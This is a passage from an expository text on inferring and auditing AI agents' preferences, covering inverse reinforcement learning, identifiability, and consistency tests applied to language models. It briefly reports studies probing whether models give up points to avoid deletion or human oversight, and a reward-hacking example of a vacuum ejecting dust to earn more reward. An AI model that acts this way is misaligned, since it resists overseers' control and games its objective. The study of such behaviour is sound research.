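Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but it may not be the agent's actual reward function. Krishnamurthy, whose main application is inferring the objective of an adversary's radar, prefers to estimate the whole set of utility functions that fit the observed behavior. An auditor can then report a conclusion with some confidence if it holds for every function in the set.

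### Allowing for mistakes

A strictly optimal agent never makes mistakes, so under Ng and Russell's assumption a single slip could rule out the true reward function. Most later methods assume instead that the agent usually takes better actions, with

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

The precision β controls how closely the agent follows the values. At β = 0 it chooses at random. If one action has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, it chooses the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the values of actions in place of the utilities of outcomes. Under this formula, the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so the frequency of each action is evidence of how much better one action is than another.

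Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the unknown reward function r as a quantity with a probability distribution. They start with a prior, P(r), and update it on the observed actions:

P(r | actions) ∝ P(actions | r) × P(r).

The result shows which reward functions remain plausible. But if two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, no amount of data will change their relative probabilities, which depend only on the observer's prior.

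Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, derives a similar formula in a different way. The observer picks some features of behaviour, such as the average number of blood tests per patient. The method selects the most random pattern of behaviour that reproduces those averages, so that it assumes no regularity the features don't require. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A later version for uncertain results gives the rule above, except that Q also accounts for the randomness in the agent's future choices.

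### Rewards that no amount of watching can separate

Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited observations of a noisy agent. Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate and their co-authors have worked out which ones, and Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brings this work together. If the agent follows the exponential rule, and the observer knows β, γ and the results of every action, two kinds of change to the rewards do not affect the agent's behaviour.

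One of them is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This lowers the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the agent chooses each action as often as before. Suppose the discount factor is 1 and the hospital's model must close every patient record before its shift ends. We could add 5 points for opening a record and subtract 5 for closing it without changing what the model does. An auditor who read this reward function literally would conclude that the model likes opening records. The difference would matter only if the model's circumstances changed, for example if shifts could end with records still open. A model with the added points would then have a reason to open as many records as it could.

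The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Say 30% of patients in a group have a tumour. A model that gets 10 points whenever a biopsy finds a tumour averages 3 points per biopsy, so it behaves just like a model that gets 3 points for every biopsy, whatever the result. We can't tell from these patients whether the model values finding tumours or performing biopsies. In a group where 60% have tumours, the first reward averages 6 points per biopsy, while the second is still 3.

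An agent that always takes the best action leaves the observer with even more candidate reward functions, because it never shows how much better one action is than another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, which leads to the exponential rule. They found that observing behavior under the same reward but two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, can identify the reward up to a constant. Auditors therefore have a reason to watch an agent in several deliberately different settings instead of collecting more data in one.

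### When the assumed decision process is slightly wrong

These results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent decides. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that the standard models are wrong in most applications, and they examine exactly when a wrong model still leads to the right conclusion.

Some errors are harmless. If an agent has a precision of 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards will be twice as large as the true ones, but their ratios will be correct.

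An error in the discount factor can be much worse. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 50 steps later, the later reward must be 1/0.95^50, or about 13. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will instead calculate 1/0.99^50, or about 1.65. An error of only 0.04 in the discount factor thus makes the observer underestimate the later reward by a factor of about eight. Skalse and Abate's later analysis suggests that this sensitivity is general, and that very mild errors in the assumed decision process can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

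Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent had, an error that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021. If the model discharged a patient without a test because the laboratory was closed, its decision is not evidence that it undervalues testing.

### False beliefs and broken plans

One remedy is to include the agent's likely errors in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who may have false beliefs or make plans that they later abandon. In its example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets that has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two identical branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to her than D2. She takes the shortest route towards the cafe, but it passes D2 and she eats there. Neither preference alone explains this, because if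 she preferred donuts she should have gone to D1, and if she preferred the cafe she should have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. It multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose that k = 1, that donuts have a utility of 6 and a cafe meal 15, and that D1 is two steps away, D2 three and the cafe five.

| Steps walked | Discounted value of D2 | Discounted value of the cafe |
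|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 3 (at the door of D2) | 6.00 | 5.00 |

At the start, D1 is worth 2, so the cafe is worth more than either branch. At the door of D2, Alice changes her mind. A constant discount factor could not produce this reversal. The cafe is always two steps further away than D2, so the ratio between their values would never change. An observer who knows k and the distances can also bound the utility of the cafe meal. It must be more than 12, or Alice would have gone to D1, and less than 18, or she would have resisted D2.

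Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar preferences but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the cafe. But if the longer route also passes the Noodle Shop, and the shop is closed, Beth may instead have taken it because she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open, then settled for the cafe when she found that it wasn't.

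The researchers' program considers these explanations together by computing a joint probability distribution over the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or free of such discounting). The researchers gave it three walks by one agent, who ate at the Donut Store twice and reached the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as random error.

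The researchers had no true preference to check this against, so they compared it with people's judgments. Of 50 participants who saw the same walks, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the agent preferred the cafe. Neither figure is far from even odds, so the example is weak evidence that the agent preferred the cafe. It does show that the option an agent chooses most often need not be the one it values most. The answer also depends on which errors the program allows for. It has no term for a taste for variety, for example, which might also explain two visits to one place and one to another. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a general theorem about how far behaviour alone can separate preferences from planning errors.

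### Estimating the costs behind a diagnosis

A single diagnosis requires no planning over time, so the auditor only has to separate the agent's beliefs, how bad it considers each kind of mistake, and random error. Suppose an agent flags every patient whose chance of illness it reports as above 0.2, and clears everyone else. If its reports match its beliefs, it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm (0.8/0.2). But if its reports are too high, and it believes 0.1 when it reports 0.2, the ratio is nine (0.9/0.1). The agent's reports and decisions are the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from these data which ratio is right. Such errors matter most at low probabilities. If the threshold were a reported 0.5 and the agent believed 0.4, the ratio would change only from 1 to 1.5.

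In their diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues also let models decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four domains. The structural heart disease and diabetes domains came from large patient datasets, while fever and colic in children came from probability networks that clinicians had specified.

1. Describe a patient and ask for the probability p that the patient has the condition.
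2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. This gives three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. Assign unknown costs to a false alarm (c_FP), a miss (c_FN) and a deferral (c_D). The expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition, p × c_FN for ruling it out and c_D for deferring.
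4. Assume that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected loss), and find the costs that make the model's decisions most probable.
5. Divide the costs of a miss and of a deferral by the cost of a false alarm, and report the two ratios.
6. For each patient, work out which action has the lowest expected loss under the fitted costs, and count how often the model took it.

The fourth step fixes the precision at 1, so the scale of the fitted costs depends on how random the model's choices are, as it does for Bradley–Terry utilities, and only the ratios between costs are meaningful.

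The last step gives a consistency score. The table shows the scores when the prompt contained only the patient's description, when it also contained the model's own earlier probability, and when it contained the true probability.

| Model | Description only | With the model's own probability | With the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
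| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The scores for the description alone averaged 65.2% for colic, 66.2% for fever, 73.0% for heart disease and 86.8% for diabetes. An agent that picked among the three actions at random would score about 33%, so the fitted costs describe a good part of what the models did, but they leave an average of 13% to 35% of decisions unexplained, depending on the domain.

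A high score can also be misleading, because a model that takes the same action almost every time is easy to fit. Yamin and colleagues found that some models nearly always deferred when they saw only the description. If a model defers on 98 patients out of 100, any utility function that makes deferring always best will score 98%. An auditor should therefore compare each score with the score from always predicting the model's most common action. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes, which is hard to interpret without this comparison.

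Constant deferral also hides how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm, which is the ratio the hospital cares about. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0.4 for a deferral, deferring is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.6. As the penalty for deferring falls towards zero, this range widens to cover nearly every patient. The ratio must then be estimated from the few patients outside the range, and if there are none, a wide range of ratios fits the model's choices equally well.

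Every model scored higher when the prompt included a probability, and GPT-5 with high reasoning then followed its fitted costs perfectly. But a supplied probability also shifts the fitted costs and makes the models more decisive, so the higher scores show only how a model acts on an explicit probability. It may act differently on a list of symptoms.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether errors in the reported probabilities would distort the costs. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios for the description-only prompt by at most 1% to 2.5%. Replacing each probability with the average of five answers changed them by less than 2%. These results suggest that random error has little effect, since it tends to cancel out over many patients. They don't address consistent error, such as that of the agent that reports 0.2 and believes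 0.1, which doesn't cancel out.

Another of their checks compares patients with the same reported probability. If the model's decisions about these patients differ, and the differences track who is really ill, the model must be using information that its report omits. They also check whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose the condition as its reported probability rises. An agent that always reports double its real belief would pass both tests, since doubling keeps the patients in the same order. A better check for this error would be to offer the agent a choice between a bet that the patient is ill and a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until it is indifferent.

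### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

When decisions span several rounds, the auditor also has to model planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Each model played games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

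- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the contributor money but raises the players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose much of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is how much effort to put into extracting from a shared stock, which can collapse.

Every game also has an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports separately from the money. This allows the researchers to use one utility function for all three:

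U = (1/10) × { θ_m [(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq |X − Y| + θ_env E }.

X is the model's own total payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative θ_eq means the model prefers unequal payoffs. The altruism parameter θ_a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's payoff, so it is 0 for a purely selfish player.

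This function alone isn't enough to interpret a contribution. Suppose that in the public goods game each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and that the model cares only about money. Contributing a token costs the model 0.6 and gains the partner 0.8, so in a single round contributing is worthwhile only if θ_a is above about 0.43. But if the partner copies the model's previous move, each token the model contributes also brings it 0.8 in the next round. Even a selfish model should then contribute, provided it plans ahead and values the next round at more than 75% of the present one. If it plans only one step ahead, it will contribute nothing. The last round distinguishes altruism from far-sighted selfishness, because a selfish model no longer has a future reply from the partner to gain from.

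Abels and colleagues therefore fit five further parameters, which describe how the model turns its preferences into choices.

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, δ | How much weight later rounds get |
| Limited planning, ω | How often the model considers only the current round |
| Precision, β | How closely choices follow the calculated values |
| Repetition, b | A tendency to repeat the last move, or to avoid it if b is negative |
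| Lapse rate, ε | How often the model picks a move at random |

They calculate the value q(s, a) of every possible move twice, once looking ahead to the end of the game and once for the current round only. In each case the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β q(s, a) + bR), where R is 1 if the move repeats the last one and 0 otherwise. Calling these two sets of probabilities p_full and p_one, the overall probability of a move is

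P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [ (1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s) ] + ε/11,

since there are eleven possible moves. A Bayesian fit then finds which combinations of preferences and decision parameters make the observed moves probable. For each preference, the researchers report a range that takes account of every plausible setting of the other parameters.

The prompt states the partner's rule, so the researchers don't have to guess what the model believes about it, whereas Yamin and colleagues had to ask for beliefs. The researchers drew 500 scenarios per game, with different lengths, payoffs and partners, so that different preferences would favour different moves. They ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each to see how much of the variation is random.

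To test the approach, they instructed the models to adopt 23 profiles with known priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the parameters to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted the moves in the rest. Fitting preferences and decision parameters together predicted these moves better than fixing the preferences at the instructed values and fitting only the decision parameters. It also did better on most measures than fitting only the preferences and assuming nearly perfect planning. The fitted models had some predictive value in the other games, but preferences estimated from one-off survey-style choices did not consistently predict play.

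Better prediction doesn't prove that the fit has correctly separated preferences from mistakes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give a unique separation. A low contribution can result from little concern for the partner, heavy discounting or limited planning, and the fit can compensate for less of one with more of another. Their priors favour good planning and precise choice, so when the data don't settle which explanation is right, the method will tend to attribute a low contribution to selfishness.

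The common-pool game may show how much this can matter. For the profile that cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment should be 1. It averaged 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely there. Another possible reason is that taking less from the stock can increase a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so a selfish player and an environmentalist will sometimes make the same move. An auditor could not tell them apart by running more rounds of the same kind, and would need scenarios in which protecting the stock reduces the player's earnings.

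## Testing the choices for inconsistency

A computer can fit a utility function to any set of choices, even contradictory ones, because fitting only finds the function that matches them best. An auditor therefore has to test the choices themselves. Each of the usual tests counts how often the agent breaks a rule that an agent with a utility function would follow. Some violations are only random error, so to interpret the count, the auditor has to know how many violations to expect from an agent that has a utility function but sometimes errs, and how many from one that chooses at random.

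*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports six tests on twelve models, with investment portfolios as the options. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the permitted letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal chances | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
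| Transitivity | Avoid preference cycles | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Switch its choice at some point as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Low completeness means stray answers, and low reflexivity is position bias. The other four tests concern the preferences themselves.

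### Preference cycles

To look for a preference cycle, the auditor picks three outcomes, asks about each pair in a separate conversation, and checks whether the answers form a loop.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again and $3 less. A hundred rounds of this "money pump" would cost it $300. The agent will keep paying if it judges each offer separately, but it could refuse the first trade if it foresaw the later ones.

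Random error can also produce loops. An agent that answers the three questions about A, B and C by flipping a coin will form a loop 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are loops. Even an agent that fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly will form some. If it chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 90%, asking each question once will produce a loop about 11% of the time. This falls to 0.02% if the outcomes are far enough apart that it chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time.

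Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three at random from their 500 outcomes and found that loops were much rarer in more capable models. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, so these were clearly not choosing at random. But the outcomes were as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, which made most comparisons easy. The same models might form more loops if every set contained three outcomes of similar value.

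The portfolios in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* are more alike. The study also corrected for position bias, and it counted a model as preferring the portfolio it was more likely to choose, instead of relying on single answers. It scored a set of three portfolios only if the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then checked whether the model also preferred A to C. Choosing at random would score 0.5. Four models scored 1.000 and seven others scored at least 0.957. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, but this may be based on few sets because the researchers limited the size of some tests on commercial models to save money.

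### Monotonicity

Improving an option should not make an agent less likely to choose it. An agent that breaks this rule will sometimes accept less when it could have had more without giving up anything extra.

An easy way to test choices for inconsistency is to offer two options, one of which is better in every respect. All twelve models favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk in every such pair. However, a model that compared only returns would also have scored perfectly.

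*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". They kept 100 ladders after discarding those whose order was doubtful. They compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives, asking 20 times per pair, half with the two options in each order. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative only if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next.

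The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. But when asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the stronger version 97.3% of the time, so the failures mostly contradict the models' own rankings. A web summary, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which the steps run from faint contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life, each lasting ten minutes, and the alternative is saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose happiness over saving the alligator when the happiness was ordinary than when it was mild.

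This can amount to a preference cycle. If the model prefers happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to happiness, a trader could repeatedly take money from it by offering each swap in turn. The test also counts much smaller failures, such as a fall from 95% to 90%, even though the model still prefers both steps to the alternative. If every step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only about 61% of the series would pass, because each series has six chances to fail.

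A fall doesn't always rule out a utility function either. In a Bradley–Terry model, a fall that isn't due to chance does rule one out, because an outcome with a higher utility must be chosen more often over any given alternative. In a Thurstone model, the kind that Mazeika and colleagues fit, an outcome can have a higher average utility but also a more variable one. Suppose the alternative has a mean utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower step has a fixed utility of 1, and the higher step has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent will prefer the higher step to the lower one 58% of the time, but it will choose the lower step over the alternative 98% of the time and the higher step only 86% of the time.

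The test is also too easy for some models to pass. A model that always picks the first-listed option will pass every time, because it will choose the ladder outcome exactly half the time at every step. A model that always prefers the fixed alternative will also pass every time. The curves for Opus 4.6 were unusually flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its high score probably comes from curves that hardly change. A version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend. The researchers calculated its choice rates from token probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 answers.

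### Irrelevant alternatives

Suppose the odds that an agent chooses A over B are 2 to 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires those odds to stay the same when a third option is added. The Bradley–Terry model has this property when it is extended to more than two options, because the odds between A and B depend only on the utilities of A and B.

A sensible agent can break this rule. In a standard example from economics, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so she does each half the time. Then the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She will probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses. The odds of her driving rather than taking the red bus would then double, but nothing is wrong with her preferences.

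It is harder to excuse an agent that responds to an option worse than both of the others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either A or B, then measured the change D in the log-odds between A and B. The score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

which is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Gemma 4 31B's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

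The same difference in utility moves Gemma's log-odds about forty times as much as Llama's, which makes Gemma look far worse when the models are compared by change in log-odds. Dividing each model's change by its scale parameter κ gives the increase in one portfolio's expected return that would have had the same effect. That increase is about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. This conversion is rough because it starts from average scores, but it moves Gemma from last place to first among the seven open-weight models.

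A change in the odds costs the agent something only if it changes a choice. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when only those two are available, but prefers B to A when C is also available. A trader can charge it $1 to exchange A for B while C is available, then withdraw C and charge it $1 to change back. The study found that models' rankings were fairly stable and mainly the strength of their preferences changed, so this trick should work only for options that a model values almost equally.

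### Asking for the same value in two ways

An auditor can also measure the same preference with two different questions and check that the answers agree. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then judged values on that person's behalf. The results therefore concern the models' estimates of someone else's preferences.

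One question asked for the highest price the person would pay for an item. The other offered two items at listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If item x costs p and item y costs q, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p],

where U is the item's value in dollars. Say a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300, and up to $550 for another listed at $420. The second flight is the better deal by $30, so its price could rise by $30 before she became indifferent. If the model instead answers that the price would have to fall by $20, its two answers recommend different flights.

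The researchers asked each model the same 300 questions 15 times. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, they clearly favoured opposite choices.

Ford and colleagues also tested whether a single set of dollar values could fit all of a model's average answers. They ran the test separately for three descriptions of each kind of purchase (flights, apartments and hotels). Five models failed in all nine cases, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The best-fitting values missed the answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The 45% miss was Qwen's, so Qwen probably failed less often because its answers were noisier, which makes inconsistency harder to detect.

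Another check compares a direct valuation with the sum of smaller steps. This can expose an agent that has no preference cycle but can still lose money. Suppose an agent values A at $10 more than B, and B at $10 more than C, but A at only $12 more than C. A trader could give it C and $12 in exchange for A, then charge it $10 to exchange C for B and another $10 to exchange B for A, leaving it with A again but $8 poorer. Between 6% and 69% of the models' direct valuations differed significantly from the sum of the steps, though these differences were generally smaller than those between the two kinds of question.

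All of this assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. People's valuations also change with the wording of the question. Ford and colleagues did not test people, so their results do not show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

### Choices under a budget

Economists have a separate test for agents that divide a budget between goods. An auditor could give the hospital's model a fixed sum to spend on blood tests and scans, vary their prices, and record what it buys.

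The test assumes that the agent always prefers more of a good to less. If it buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost the same, it must rank x at least as high as y. If y would have cost less, it must rank x strictly higher, since it could have bought y and spent the difference on more of something. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids contradictions among these rankings. If the agent's purchases imply that it ranks x at least as high as y, y at least as high as z, and so on down to w, no purchase may imply that it ranks w strictly above x.

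Suppose an agent makes two purchases. The first number in each pair refers to blood tests and the second to scans.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Other bundle | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |

The first purchase implies that the agent strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), and the second implies the reverse, which violates GARP. If the agent actually prefers (2, 4), it wasted money on the first purchase. At those prices, 10 would have bought 2.5 blood tests and 5 scans, which is more of both than (2, 4).

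Afriat's theorem connects this test to utility functions. As Krishnamurthy explains, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with every good explains them all. Such a function exists exactly when we can find a number φ and a positive number λ for each purchase so that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k × (cost of bundle s at prices k − cost of bundle k at prices k).

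Here φ_k is the utility of bundle k, and λ_k is how much an extra unit of money was worth to the agent at the time. In the example, the difference in cost is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, which gives

- φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 2λ₁
- φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. With more purchases, linear programming can check all the inequalities at once.

The theorem also implies that if any increasing utility function explains the purchases, so does a continuous one with diminishing returns. An auditor therefore can't use a finite set of purchases to show that an agent lacks diminishing returns.

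GARP tests whether the agent's choices contradict each other, and the critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. The auditor multiplies every budget by a fraction e when working out which other bundles the agent could have afforded, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the other bundle costs 8 out of a budget of 10 each time, so the contradiction remains for any e above 0.8. At 0.8, the agent could only just have afforded the other bundle, which is compatible with indifference between the two, so the index is 0.8.

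An index of 1 means no contradiction, and an index of 0.8 means the agent may be wasting as much as 20% of its budget. A trader could exploit the waste by buying (4, 2) for 8 at the second prices and selling it to the agent for 10 at the first, then buying (2, 4) at the first prices and selling it to the agent at the second. The total profit would be 4 on sales of 20.

### Could random choices pass?

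The power of a test is the probability that it catches an agent that breaks the rule. A test with only two budgets like those above has very little power. An agent that spends each budget at random contradicts itself only if both purchases fall in the part of their budget line that the other budget could have afforded. This part is one third of each line, so the agent fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and passes 89% of the time. With twenty separate pairs like these, it would pass less than 10% of the time. If the prices stayed the same and only the size of the budget varied, no agent that spent its whole budget could fail.

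Mazeika and colleagues note that language models behaved rationally in earlier budget experiments, but that those experiments covered only a handful of scenarios. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random agent would pass the same tests. An auditor can estimate this rate by simulating a random agent, and should report it beside the real agent's result.

The continuity test in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also has little power. It compares a reference portfolio with a series of others, running from one the model likes less than the reference to one it likes more. The model passes if its preference switches somewhere among the portfolios in between. With five portfolios in between, a model choosing at random would pass 94% of the time, so the models' perfect scores are weak evidence that their preferences change smoothly.

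### Trade-offs and job offers

An agent with consistent preferences can also fail a test. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, prompted eight models to maximise their points in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought something the model might want to avoid, such as deletion, human oversight or a loss of computing power. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the severity of the threat or the length of the free time from 0 to 10 and ran each level 50 times.

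A combination of model and version counted as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially as the level rose and never moved back. Only 5 of the 48 combinations met this standard. Another 17 showed a "weak" trade-off and 26 showed none.

But a model that always takes the 3 points is obeying its instructions and is perfectly consistent. Claude Opus 4.1's choices did not change in four versions, and all four count among the 26. Some of the "weak" cases also involved large changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched completely from one choice to another as restrictions on its capabilities grew more severe, but not regularly enough to count as coherent. With 50 answers per level, chance alone can cause such irregularities. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring levels were 50% and 60%, the observed rates would come out in the wrong order about 13% of the time. So these models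 gave up points in a large and orderly way in only 5 of the 48 combinations, but many of the other 43 may still fit a utility function.

Job-search choices test consistency over time. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, 2025) gave models a task in which an agent receives job offers and decides whether to accept one or wait. An observer can infer the agent's patience from the offers it turns down.

Suppose an agent gets one job offer each year, any job it accepts lasts forever, waiting pays nothing, and the agent cares only about its discounted pay. If every offer is equally likely to be $50,000 or $100,000 a year, accepting the lower one makes sense only with a yearly discount factor of at most 2/3. If the offers are instead $80,000 or $100,000, rejecting the lower one makes sense only with a discount factor of at least 8/9. No single discount factor fits an agent that does both.

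Cook found that such an account could not always explain the models' responses, some of which suggested inconsistent preferences. The same research found more orderly behaviour in simpler games about dividing money, where most models favoured equal splits, but hiding the games' social context moved the models towards maximising their own payoff.

### Why models pass some tests and fail others

Models choose most consistently when the options are far apart and the question always has the same form. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that a model gives each permitted answer one score within a single prompt, so its ranking there cannot contain a loop. Contradictions arise only between prompts. The portfolio questions differ only in their numbers, so there is little to make a model treat them differently. Ford and colleagues changed the question itself, and their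 two questions may lead a model to estimate values in different ways.

Rankings are also more stable than strengths of preference. Tests for cycles use only the order of the options. Tests of independence of irrelevant alternatives and of the dollar valuations also depend on how strongly a model prefers one option to another, so a model can pass the cycle tests and fail the others without the results contradicting each other.

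Results also varied by subject. With reasoning switched on, models passed 89% of the ladder tests about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the text used to train the models contains more disagreement about freedom and religion than about saving lives. They argue that noise would have affected every subject equally. But noise has more effect when two options are close in value, so it could also explain the pattern if models found the outcomes about freedom closer in value to the alternatives.

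It's less clear whether more capable models are more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that they were, but in the ladder test without reasoning, the full-size GPT-5.4 passed only 41.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 25.3% for Nano, the smallest version. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Some of these differences may come from how flat each model's curves are.

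### Consistent preferences can still be bad

An agent that ranks every outcome in exactly the wrong order has no preference cycles, because replacing a utility function u with −u reverses every preference without creating a contradiction. The hospital's model could treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed disease, apply that ratio in every case, and miss most of the patients it should have flagged. A monotonicity test can detect a model that prefers more missed diseases to fewer, but not one that prefers fewer of both errors and weighs them wrongly against each other.

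Ajayi and colleagues therefore treat coherent values and reasonable values as separate requirements for trusting an agent. If an agent's values are incoherent, its good choices in one situation are a poor guide to its choices in another. But a coherent agent with unreasonable values will predictably make bad choices. Mazeika and colleagues report that models' preferences are coherent and that they include values the researchers call shocking. Ford and colleagues make a similar point about models that choose on someone's behalf. A model could assign perfectly consistent dollar values to a customer's flights and hotels, and the customer might still reject those values.

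## Using explanations of behaviour to find flawed preferences

Tests for contradictions can't find a preference that is consistent but unwanted. An agent's score often doesn't reveal one either, because an agent trained on a badly chosen reward can score extremely well by doing the wrong thing. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can spend longer cleaning. Its total reward looks good, so the problem is noticeable only to someone who checks how it earned that reward.

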